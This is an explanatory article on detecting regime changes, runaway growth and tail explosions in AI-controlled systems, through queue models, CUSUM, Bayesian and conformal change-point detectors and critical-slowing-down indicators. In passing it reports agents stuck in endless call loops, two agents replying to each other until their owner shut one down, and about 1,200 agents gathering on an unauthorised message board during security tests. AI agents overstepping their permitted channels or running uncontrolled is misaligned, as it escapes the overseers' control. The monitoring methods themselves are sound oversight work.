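# Detecting nonlinear hazards in AI-controlled systems: regime changes, runaway growth, tail explosions and predictor disagreement

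## Time series, feedback and hazards in systems run by AI

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the height of a plasma every millisecond, the price of a share at every trade, or the number of tasks waiting for a group of software agents every minute. When an AI system runs a process, engineers can search the process's time series for signs that its behaviour has changed or is about to change, that it is growing out of control, or that it has begun to produce much larger extremes. These are nonlinear hazards, in which a small change in conditions produces a disproportionate change in behaviour.

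Methods for detecting nonlinear hazards come from several fields that worked mostly separately, and there is no established field called "nonlinear hazard detection". Statisticians developed tests for abrupt changes in a series, and ecologists looked for signs that a lake or fishery was close to collapse. Chemical engineers studied reactors that heat themselves until they explode. The mathematics of extreme losses comes largely from finance and insurance. Weather forecasting contributed the practice of running several forecasts side by side, and machine learning contributed detectors trained on examples. Researchers developed most of these methods on processes that no AI controlled, so the test results may not hold when an AI is in control.

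### What an AI-controlled system is

In an AI-controlled system, a learned model receives the outputs of a process and chooses its next inputs at each step. One example is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a controller by trial and reward in a simulator, then let it take over on the real machine in more than ten discharges. The output is the measured height of the plasma, and the input is the voltage on a coil. In seven representative discharges, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, list demonstrations of learned magnetic control for five tokamaks.

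Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment with a fleet of software agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Fortune (2026) reported the experiment in January 2026. Planner agents explored a body of code, created tasks and could start further planners for particular areas. Hundreds of worker agents worked on the tasks, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The fleet ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Fleets have since grown. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a count of about 1,200 agents on a single unauthorised message board during OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026.

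On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes while high-frequency trading programs reacted to one another's orders. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), later studies concluded that the programs did not cause this "flash crash" but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The programs may not have been learned models, but a learned trading system would enter the same kind of feedback loop, at a speed that leaves human overseers little time to react.

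Several terms apply to all three systems. The *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what happens next. For the plasma, Xing and colleagues define it as the electric currents in the coils, the surrounding metal and the plasma. The record holds only measurements that depend on these currents, and records usually capture only part of the state. A *slowly changing condition* is something outside the state that barely changes from one step to the next but shifts over a longer time, such as the difficulty of the code a fleet is working on. *Feedback* means that an output returns as part of a later input, where it may dampen or amplify a deviation. A *stable state* is one the system returns to after a small disturbance. A *regime* is a pattern of behaviour, whether a steady level or a regular oscillation, that lasts until something moves the system out of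 it.

Some regime changes are intentional. The controller that Adishchev and colleagues trained has to move a simulated plasma from a regime in which it rests against the inner wall to one in which the magnetic field holds it clear. In 1,024 test scenarios, the controller achieved the transition in 86% and was still in the new regime at the end in 58%. A monitor for such a machine has to distinguish the changes the operators want from those they don't.

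### A queue of tasks that creates its own work

A small model makes the hazards easier to tell apart. Suppose that AI agents work through a queue, that in each time step they finish every task then waiting, and that each finished task creates on average *a* new ones: a test to run, a bug to fix, a question for another agent. If x(t) is the number of tasks waiting at step t, then

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

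where "noise" stands for the tasks that arrive from outside, some steady number per step plus random fluctuation. The factor *a* is the multiplier: it carries a deviation from one step to the next. After t steps an extra hundred tasks have turned into 100·aᵗ.

When a is below 1, the surge dies out and the queue has a stable state. Each outside task leads to a + a² + a³ + … further tasks, for a total of 1/(1−a) including itself. The average queue is this total multiplied by the number of outside tasks arriving per step, which the table assumes is ten.

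| Multiplier a | Average queue | What happens to a surge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | halves every step |
| 0.9 | 100 | halves in about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | halves in about 69 steps |
| 1.1 | none: the queue grows without limit | doubles in about 7 steps |

When the multiplier is just below 1, the queue is still stable, but it recovers so slowly that the next surge arrives before the last has cleared, and the fluctuations accumulate. At exactly 1 disturbances never fade, and above 1 they grow in proportion to their size. The uncontrolled plasma in EXL-50U has a multiplier above 1, so any vertical displacement grows exponentially. The controller has to bring the multiplier of the combined plasma and controller below 1.

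A programming oversight can give agent software a multiplier of 1, meaning that each call leads to one more. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that calls a language model again whenever the model's reply requests another web search, and adds each exchange to the next input. Because the program has no limit on the number of rounds, the calls can continue indefinitely, with longer inputs each time. They scanned 6,549 repositories of agent software for such loops and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects, under 1% of those scanned. This share is better read as a lower bound, since their tool finds only loops visible in the source code. Loops can also form between agents that are each harmless alone. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents kept answering each other until their owner shut one down.

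The multiplier may also vary, for example taking the value 0.4 or 1.4 at each step with equal probability, depending on the kind of work that arrives. Its average is then 0.9, and the long-run average of the queue is 100 tasks, the same as with a constant 0.9. But ten steps in a row at 1.4 multiply the queue by about 29, and at one step per second such a run occurs about every half hour. Each additional step at 1.4 halves the probability of the run and multiplies the queue by another 1.4. The probability of very large queues therefore falls only slowly as their size increases, a property called heavy tails.

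### What the linear model leaves out

The model is linear in the queue because each waiting task generates new ones at the same rate whether the queue holds ten tasks or ten thousand. It is not linear in *a*, as the jump from 100 to 1,000 tasks in the table shows. A linear model can only settle at one level or grow forever. Real systems are nonlinear because the multiplier *a* depends on the length of the queue. If *a* falls below 1 as the queue lengthens, growth levels off. If *a* rises above 1 beyond some length and falls below 1 again at a greater length, a large enough surge carries the queue to a second stable state. If *a* rises above 1 and stays there, the queue grows without limit.

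Computer servers are the best worked-out case. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds resends its request, up to three times. Arrivals rise to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then return to normal. Because of the retries, the queue stays full for more than 600 seconds after the spike ends, while useful work stays near zero. Without retries, the backlog would drain in a time proportional to its length. The queue tends to stay full once it exceeds about 100 requests, because the wait is then about 10 seconds, which is past the 9-second limit, and clients start resending. Shorter queues tend to clear.

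Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, build a similar model, with a server that handles 35 requests per step against a normal load of 30. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grows without bound, even though the load has returned to 30. In this model the queue has unlimited room and clients retry indefinitely. Alvaro and colleagues give the queue a maximum length and the clients three retries, and their system gets stuck at a high level instead of growing without bound. The same feedback can therefore lead to a second regime or to unlimited growth, and the two may look alike early in the record, when the queue has only begun to grow.

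These are simulations of ordinary servers, and nobody seems to have published an equally careful study of an agent fleet, but the conditions for the same behavior exist there. In Cursor's first design, agents claimed tasks by locking a shared file, and Lin reports that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, mostly because they were waiting for one another. Physical controllers are also limited by their hardware. The coil voltage in EXL-50U has a maximum, and once a displacement is too large for the full voltage to reverse, the loop's multiplier is above 1 again whatever the controller does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through hardware, lists this saturation and out-of-date state estimates among the faults that can turn an acceptable command into unsafe motion.

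### Three hazards and a sign of danger

A *regime change* is a lasting shift from one regime to another. In the queue, this happens when new instructions to the agents raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 and the average goes from 20 tasks to 100, or when a surge pushes a queue with retries over its threshold. A single step with 300 tasks, followed by a return to normal, is an outlier, and a rise of one task a day is a drift. *Runaway growth* is growth that feeds on itself, with a multiplier above 1, so the recorded increases get larger as the queue gets longer. In a *tail explosion*, extremes become much larger or more frequent while typical values look the same. This happens, for example, when a multiplier that had stayed close to 0.9 begins to swing between 0.4 and 1.4. Monitoring only the average queue would not reveal the change.

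Regime changes, runaway growth and tail explosions can follow one another. In the server with retries, a short runaway ends in a regime change. The three hazards still need different statistics, because a test for a shifted average can barely detect a tail explosion, and a check on the size of extremes is slow to detect growth that is still small.

Disagreement between predictors is a property of the forecasts, not of the system. Suppose three models are fitted to a record in which the queue never exceeded 60. One extrapolates in a straight line, another lets growth level off, and the third includes a threshold at 100. Their forecasts agree up to 60, because all three fit the same data, but diverge at 90. The queue may not be in trouble yet, but the record no longer determines what comes next, which is a good reason for caution. Agreement at 90 would not show that the forecasts were right,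 since three straight-line models would still agree there and could all be wrong.

"Phase transition" is often used in this context, in two senses. Strictly, it means an abrupt collective change in a system of very many parts, such as the freezing of water, and the theory becomes exact only as the number of parts goes to infinity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the term loosely, for any abrupt qualitative shift that follows a small external change. It equates this with a bifurcation, a value of a slowly changing condition at which a stable state appears, vanishes or loses its stability. Its example is a game between learning agents in which changing the amount of random exploration alters how many equilibria exist and which are stable. This can happen with only a few agents. Results that physicists derived for enormous numbers of particles may fail for twelve hundred agents, and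 have no obvious application to the height of one plasma, so "regime change" is the safer term for the loose sense.

### Detecting a change and predicting one

A *detector* is a rule that turns the record so far into a score. It raises an *alarm* when the score crosses a chosen threshold. A *false alarm* is an alarm with no dangerous event behind it, and the *lead time* is the time between an alarm and the event it warns of. In the server that Alvaro and colleagues simulate, arrivals during the spike exceed capacity by 10 requests a second, so the queue passes 100 within about ten seconds. An alarm at a length of 50 would give about five seconds of lead time. It would also go off often, because ordinary fluctuations keep the queue at 50 or above about 8% of the time, by the standard formula for such a queue without retries.

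Detection means recognising a change that has already begun, and prediction means giving an alarm before it begins. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), a review of the ecological work, says that detection may be enough if the response is quick compared with the damage, but that only prediction helps if the response takes long to put in place. Plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds (*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, 2025), too fast for any response that waits for a person. When a fleet of coding agents creates too much work over an afternoon, someone has time to stop it.

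Prediction is also harder than detection. Detection compares the system with its own past, but prediction needs some trace of the coming change in earlier data, and there may be none. Boettiger and colleagues describe two ways for a system to leave a stable state. A slow change in conditions can wear away the stability, which may leave traces, or a single large disturbance can push the system across the threshold while conditions stay the same. The spike in the server's load is of the second kind, and the queue's earlier behaviour contains no sign of it. The two also combine, because smaller disturbances are enough to push the system across the threshold as conditions deteriorate.

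Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a random dangerous case a higher score than a random harmless one. Ten dangerous and ten harmless records make 100 pairs, so if the dangerous record scores higher in 80 of them, the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparisons because it does not depend on a threshold, but it doesn't measure lead time, so a detector that reacts only once the queue is full can score 1. It also doesn't reflect how rare danger is. If one hour in a thousand is dangerous, a detector that catches 90% of dangerous hours and raises an alarm in 10% of harmless ones will produce about 110 false alarms for every real one.

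## Sudden regime change and how it is detected

A *change-point* is a moment when a process switches to a different probability distribution and keeps following it. Engineers have only the recorded data, in which outliers, drifts and seasonal swings can look much like a change-point.

An outlier is hard to recognise when the system recovers slowly. In a queue with a multiplier of 0.9, an accidental batch of 300 tasks still adds about 140 to the queue after seven steps and about 70 after fourteen. Viewed over only those fourteen steps, the outlier looks like a lasting jump in the queue's length.

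An abrupt change in the multiplier can also look like a gradual drift in the queue. When new instructions raise the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.9 in a single step, the queue climbs slowly toward its new average of 100 tasks, reaching about 60 after seven steps and about 80 after fourteen.

Seasonal swings repeat, so comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays usually removes them. This fails when the cycle is longer than the record. A monitor installed in October has no earlier December to compare with, so the first end-of-year rush looks like a new regime until it ends.

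A change-point can leave the average unchanged. Suppose the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while outside arrivals fall from 10 per step to 2 and fluctuate half as much. The queue still averages 20 tasks with the same spread, but a surge now takes seven steps to halve instead of one. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, points out that such a change can leave the distribution of each observation intact. A test on averages would miss it, even though ecologists look for this slower recovery as a warning before a transition.

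### Adding up the evidence: CUSUM

The oldest detector in common use, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single value passes a limit, often three standard deviations from the average. It doesn't use earlier values, so it is slow to detect small, lasting shifts. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a procedure that adds up evidence from successive values.

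Suppose the code that a fleet of agents writes fails 20 tests an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the hours are independent of one another. An engineer wants to know when the average has risen to 25. For each new count x, CUSUM compares how probable x is under the new distribution, f₁, and under the old one, f₀:

ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)].

This *log-likelihood ratio* is positive when x fits the new distribution better and negative when it fits the old one better. For a bell-shaped distribution and a shift of one standard deviation, it equals z − 0.5, where z is the number of standard deviations by which x exceeds the old average. The running sum is

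W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(x(n))), with W(0) = 0,

and the alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, here 4. Before a change the terms are negative on average, and the maximum keeps the sum from sinking below zero, where it would have to make up lost ground later. After a change the terms are positive on average and the sum climbs. In this invented record the average rises after hour 5.

| Hour | Failed tests | z | ℓ = z − 0.5 | W |
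| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 15 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 27 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 29 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 23 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 31 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.3: alarm |

No count comes near the Shewhart limit of 35, but CUSUM raises an alarm after five hours in a row with moderately high counts. By a standard approximation, CUSUM with a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 340 hours, or two weeks, and detects the shift after about 8 hours on average.

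The choice of threshold matters more when the shift is small. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows a simulated record whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500, too little to see by eye. A threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 samples after it occurs, while a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at sample 112. The detection was quick by chance, since the approximation used above gives an average delay of about 250 samples when the sum starts from zero.

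CUSUM assumes that the engineer knows the distributions before and after the change and that the observations are independent. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) calls these assumptions very strong, since in practice the behaviour after the change is usually unknown. Underestimating the size of the change is tolerable. If the average jumps by two standard deviations instead of one, the sum climbs by 1.5 per hour and the alarm comes sooner. If the average rises by only 0.4 standard deviations, the sum still falls by 0.1 per hour on average, so the alarm depends on a chance run of high counts and takes about 39 hours instead of 8. An error in the old average does more harm. If the fleet had been failing 22.5 tests an hour all along, and not 20, false alarms would come about every 27 hours instead of every 340.

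### What rare false alarms cost

The *average run length* is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. It rises very fast with the threshold, while the delay rises slowly, and a short argument shows why. Each time the sum returns to zero, it starts afresh. If nothing has changed, the probability that a fresh start ever accumulates evidence of b is at most e⁻ᵇ, so on average at least eᵇ starts must pass before a false alarm. After a change the sum climbs by a fixed average amount per sample, the *information per sample* I, and needs about b/I samples to reach the threshold. For rare false alarms this gives

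delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I.

I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, which measures how easy the two are to tell apart. When the mean of a normal distribution shifts by δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the detection delay.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Information per sample | Delay at a run length of 10,000 | Delay at a run length of 1,000,000 |
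| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 5 samples | 7 samples |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | about 1,800 | about 2,800 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms a hundred times rarer delays detection by only about ten more samples, from 18 to 28. (A finer approximation gives 15 and 24, so the simple formula slightly overestimates the delay here.) With one measurement a minute, a run length of 10,000 samples means a false alarm about every week and one of 1,000,000 means a false alarm about every two years, so a 28-minute delay may be acceptable. With a plasma measured every millisecond, a run length of 1,000,000 means a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and even an 18-millisecond delay may be too long.

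No detector with the same run length can do much better than this. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that as false alarms become rarer, CUSUM's delay approaches the smallest one possible. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, describes his proof, which treats CUSUM as a series of one-sided tests, much like the argument above. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at every run length.

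Both results hold when the observations are independent, each follows the old distribution before the change and the new one after it, and the designer knows both distributions. CUSUM minimises the worst-case delay over every possible time of change and every possible record before it. Xie and colleagues call this measure pessimistic. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives it from complete ignorance about how the time of change depends on earlier data, which seems a reasonable assumption when the system's own past may have set off the change. Under a milder measure that averages over the earlier record, CUSUM is optimal only in the limit.

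### Bayesian online change-point detection

An engineer who can't say what the new regime will look like can describe a range of possibilities instead. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a list of hypotheses about the *run length* r, which in their usage means the time since the last change and has nothing to do with false alarms. Each hypothesis has a probability, and every new observation updates the list as follows:

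1. Each hypothesis predicts the next value, using only the data since its supposed change-point.
2. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the value that arrived.
3. It splits each result. A share H goes to r = 0, meaning that a new regime starts with the next value, and the rest goes to a run that is one step longer.
4. It divides everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and updates each hypothesis's estimate of its regime.

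H is the *hazard*, the assumed probability of a change at any step. Suppose it is 0.01 in the example of the failing tests. The old average of 20 has held for so long that it is practically certain, and a new regime's average would be drawn from a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 15. Then the counts 32, 30 and 33 arrive. After the first count, the probability of a recent change is about 4%, because one high value could easily be chance. After the second it is about 20%, and after the third about 84%. If the change came at the first count, the first two counts put the new average near 30, which makes the third count far more likely than it would be under the old regime.

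An alarm rule has to use the total probability of the short run lengths. With a constant hazard H, the probability of r = 0 always equals H, whatever the data, because r = 0 means that a new regime starts with the next observation, which has not arrived yet.

Adams and MacKay assume that observations within a regime are independent and come from a known family of distributions, and that each regime's parameters are independent of the previous one's. They tried the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of coal-mining disasters. For the stock returns, they fixed the average at zero and let the variance change, which shows how easily the method can be used with a different model. On the well data, the run length dropped near the times of the visible jumps. However, they judged all three cases from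 graphs, without counting misses or false alarms.

Unlike CUSUM, which provides only a score, the method provides forecasts and a probability, but it has no guaranteed average run length. Its probabilities are only as good as the assumed hazard and the assumed range of new regimes. A single extreme value can also look like a very short regime, and *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the recursion to deal with this.

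### When each value depends on the last

Feedback systems rarely produce independent observations. In a queue with a multiplier of 0.5, half of any deviation carries over to the next step, so high values tend to follow high values, a pattern called *autocorrelation*. CUSUM treats the second high value as new evidence, although it largely repeats the first. With a multiplier a, the variance of a long sum is (1+a)/(1−a) times what it would be for independent values with the same spread, which is 3 times for a = 0.5 and 19 times for a = 0.9. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM designed to average 10,000 samples between false alarms would average about 100 at a = 0.5.

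*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports that, in experiments, its detector "always alarms" when it ignores autocorrelation. Estimating the variance of long sums from the data helped, mostly when the shift was not small and the autocorrelation was not strong. Vanhatalo et al. (2015) note that autocorrelation also affects how well the usual charts detect real shifts. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* warns that shuffling a record destroys its autocorrelation. This is a problem when the threshold is set by shuffling an old record many times and seeing how high the score climbs, because the threshold has to allow for that autocorrelation.

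A better remedy is to monitor forecast errors, which engineers call *innovations*. If a healthy queue follows x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 10 + fluctuation, the forecast after a queue of 30 is 25. An actual queue of 26 gives an innovation of 1, even though it is 6 above the average. When the forecasting model is right, the innovations of a healthy system are independent, and CUSUM has the run length it was designed for. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) shows that if only the constant term changes (here, the 10 outside tasks per step), the problem reduces exactly to the independent case.

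Using innovations does not restore the lost speed, however. If the whole queue shifts by one of its own standard deviations, most of that shift soon becomes part of the forecast. At a = 0.5, the information per sample falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the delay at a run length of 10,000 rises from 18 samples to about 55. At a = 0.9, the delay is about 350 samples. If outside arrivals instead rise by one of their own standard deviations, the innovations shift by the full amount and the delay returns to 18 samples.

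A change in the multiplier itself is harder to handle, because the size of the forecast error then depends on the previous value. Polunchenko and Raghavan adapt CUSUM to this case and find that, for a given run length, one value of the new multiplier makes the change hardest to detect. Such likelihood-based tests can be slow on long streams, a problem that *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) addresses.

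### Innovation monitoring for a reasoning agent

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) applies innovation monitoring to an AI agent that looks up text passages to answer questions. The agent keeps a vector that summarises its current understanding and also uses it as a forecast of the next passage. The innovation is the distance between this forecast and the vector of the passage that arrives. The monitor squares the innovation, scales it by its normal size and averages the result over the last three steps. It raises an alarm when the average exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in fault-free runs.

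In each of 120 test runs of 30 steps, the search tool received a query from a different question from step 5 on, so the agent got real passages about the wrong subject. The monitor detected the fault in 79.2% of the runs, after 7.81 steps on average. Alarms also triggered repair attempts, such as returning to an earlier state or changing how the agent used the tool, but these brought the monitor's score back to normal in only 3% of the detected cases. The share rose to 11% when Or removed the return to earlier states, and to 19% when he removed a component that limits the influence of new passages, so the full design was not the best at recovery. No run recovered without the changes to tool use.

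The detection rate is hard to judge because Or reports no false-alarm rate for fault-free runs. If the 95th percentile refers to individual scores, one fault-free score in twenty exceeds it, so a fault-free run of 30 steps, which has 28 scores, would average 1.4 exceedances. These would cluster because neighbouring scores share data, but many fault-free runs could still raise an alarm.

When the agent had no repair system, it kept adjusting its vector to whatever passages arrived, and the monitor detected the fault in only 7% of runs. As the agent's forecasts adapted to the wrong passages, its forecast errors shrank, even though it had moved far from the original question. The same can happen to any innovation monitor whose forecasting model keeps learning during operation. Keeping a frozen copy of the model for comparison avoids this, but it also causes alarms whenever the system changes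 for harmless reasons. Other tests use the disagreement between several models instead of the error of one.

### Guarantees with fewer assumptions

Recent work tries to keep the promise about false alarms without exact knowledge of the old distribution. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build their method on betting. At every step a gambler adds one unit of money and bets that the system has changed. The bets are such that, as long as nothing has changed, they do not make money on average. The gambler's capital M follows

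M(n) = L(n)·(M(n−1) + 1),

where L(n) is the factor by which the bet pays off. If nothing has changed, the expected capital at any stopping time is at most the expected number of units paid in. Any score with this property is an *e-detector*. An alarm that sounds when M reaches b therefore has an average run length of at least b, because the gambler needs b units of capital and can't expect to have more than was paid in.

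Shin and colleagues tested this on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the point difference of each game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points and that the weak team's average difference was at most −1. They set the guaranteed run length to 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, and the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. The guarantee holds even if the games are not independent, but only if the description of normal behaviour is true. It does not limit the delay in detecting a change, for which Shin and colleagues prove bounds only in special cases.

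A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises an alarm immediately with probability one half, and otherwise after 20,000 samples, has an average run length of about 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors cannot behave this way, because with an alarm threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t samples is at most t/b. With b = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 samples is at most 1%.

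*Conformal test martingales* require even less knowledge of the old distribution. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, assume only that the healthy observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The method gives each new observation a score, such as its forecast error, and ranks it among all scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The martingale is the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that some ranks will come up more often than others. If nothing has changed, the probability that this capital *ever* reaches 100 units is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends using such martingales alongside outlier screening, which judges observations one at a time.

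Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. With a threshold of 100, the median delay in detecting the switch was 55 wines using a neural network's forecast errors, and 720 using only the size of another model's errors, not their direction. The guarantee against false alarms is the same for both scores, so the detector's usefulness depends on which score is chosen.

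While nothing changes, the gambler slowly loses money, so after a long quiet period the capital may be 0.001 and have to grow 100,000-fold before the alarm. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Even in versions that control the average run length, the delay can grow with the square root of that length. They instead start a new bet at every step and combine the results. The delay then approaches ln(average run length)/I, the same as for a CUSUM designed with full knowledge of both distributions. This holds when the observations are independent and a long quiet record before the change lets the method learn what is normal. When they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the time before the change replaces the average run length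 in the formula, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time.

Exchangeability is a serious restriction for a system with feedback. The values of a healthy queue are not exchangeable because they rise and fall slowly, so their order matters. A conformal test on the raw values could therefore raise a false alarm. The errors of a good forecasting model come closer to being exchangeable. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a weighted form of these martingales for monitoring AI systems in use.

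## Warning signs before a transition

CUSUM and the other detectors described so far raise an alarm after a change has begun. To get an earlier warning, researchers have mostly looked for *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state nears certain bifurcations.

### How a stable state disappears

Suppose that the agents in a fleet get in one another's way, so that a finished task creates more follow-up work when the queue is long. With x tasks waiting, each creates 0.5 + 0.0025·x new ones on average, and u tasks arrive from outside per step:

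x(t+1) = u + 0.5·x(t) + 0.0025·x(t)² + noise.

When u = 9, the average queue length stays constant at either 20 or 180. A length of 20 is stable, because a queue of 30 shrinks back toward it. But 180 is a threshold, where a slightly shorter queue shrinks and a slightly longer one grows. As more tasks arrive from outside, the two lengths move closer together.

| Outside tasks per step | Stable level | Threshold | Multiplier near the stable level |
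| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 20 | 180 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 40 | 160 | 0.7 |
| 21 | 60 | 140 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 80 | 120 | 0.9 |
| 24.99 | 98 | 102 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| more than 25 | none | none | – |

At 25 outside tasks per step, the stable level and the threshold merge, and above 25 neither exists. This is a *fold bifurcation* (or saddle-node bifurcation). An increase from 9 to 24 outside tasks only lengthens the queue, but an increase from 24 to 26 removes its only stable state. The queue then grows without limit or, if it has a maximum length, settles at a much higher level. Once the queue has passed 120, the threshold for 24 outside tasks, reducing them to 24 again doesn't bring it back down.

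The last column gives the fraction of a small deviation that remains after each step. This multiplier is 0.5 + 0.005·x, the slope of the equation at the stable level. At 80 tasks, each task creates 0.7 others, but the multiplier is 0.9 because an extra task also increases the follow-up work from all the rest. At the fold, where the stable level and the threshold meet, the multiplier must be 1. The pull back toward the stable level is zero at both levels, so it disappears when they meet.

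The multiplier rises faster as it approaches 1, so much of the signal comes late. Here it equals 1 − 0.1·√(25−u). If arrivals increase by one a day, the multiplier takes 15 days to go from 0.6 to 0.9 and one more day to reach 1.

### From slow recovery to statistics

Engineers seldom get to disturb a running system and time its recovery. They can use the small disturbances that noise supplies at every step. Let d(t) be the deviation from the stable level, and let the noise e(t) have variance σ² and be independent of earlier values. Near the stable level,

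d(t+1) = a·d(t) + e(t).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives V = a²·V + σ² for the variance V of the queue, and therefore

V = σ²/(1−a²).

If we instead multiply both sides by d(t) and average, we get a·V. Dividing by V gives a, which is the correlation between each value and the next, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*. As the multiplier a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, so does the autocorrelation, and the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3 to 50 times the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 tasks, the queue's standard deviation rises from about 6 to 11 to 35 tasks.

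Slowing down can also make the autocorrelation fall. If a manager overreacts to every surge, long queues alternate with short ones, and the multiplier is negative. As the multiplier approaches −1, the variance still increases but the autocorrelation falls toward −1. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) found mostly this pattern in clusters of chick heart cells that a drug pushed from a regular beat into alternating long and short intervals. A monitor that triggers only when autocorrelation rises would miss this pattern.

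### The standard procedure

According to Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the past*, it was Scheffer and colleagues who proposed in 2009 to watch variance and lag-1 autocorrelation for signs of a coming transition. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. *Detrending.* Fit a smooth curve to the record and subtract it, so that only the fluctuations remain.
2. *Rolling window.* Move a window, often half as long as the record, forward one measurement at a time.
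3. *Indicators.* Calculate the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation in each window.
4. *Trend test.* Measure how consistently each indicator rises, usually with Kendall's τ.

Kendall's τ compares the values in every pair of windows. It is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If the variance in five successive windows is 1.3, 1.6, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.4, the later value is higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, so τ is 0.8. τ ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

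The choices made at each step can create or erase a signal. A curve that follows the data too closely removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal. A curve that is too stiff leaves part of the trend in the data, and that alone raises both indicators. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so their values drift up or down together for long stretches even when nothing changes. The usual significance test for τ assumes independent values, so many of these drifts pass it. A fairer test simulates a system with a constant multiplier many times and counts how often τ is at least as high as the observed value.

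The procedure also needs long records. The standard error of an estimate of a from n measurements is approximately √((1−a²)/n). To tell a multiplier of 0.6 from one of 0.5 by a margin of two standard errors, an engineer needs about 550 measurements before the change and as many after it. That takes about half a second on each side for a plasma measured every millisecond, and more than nine hours for a queue measured every minute. Measuring more often helps only up to a point, because once successive values hardly differ, the precision of the estimate depends on how many recoveries the record contains.

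### The argument from rising indicators to a coming transition

An alarm based on these indicators relies on four premises:

1. Variance and autocorrelation have really risen, and neither chance nor leftover trend explains the rise.
2. They have risen because the system recovers more slowly.
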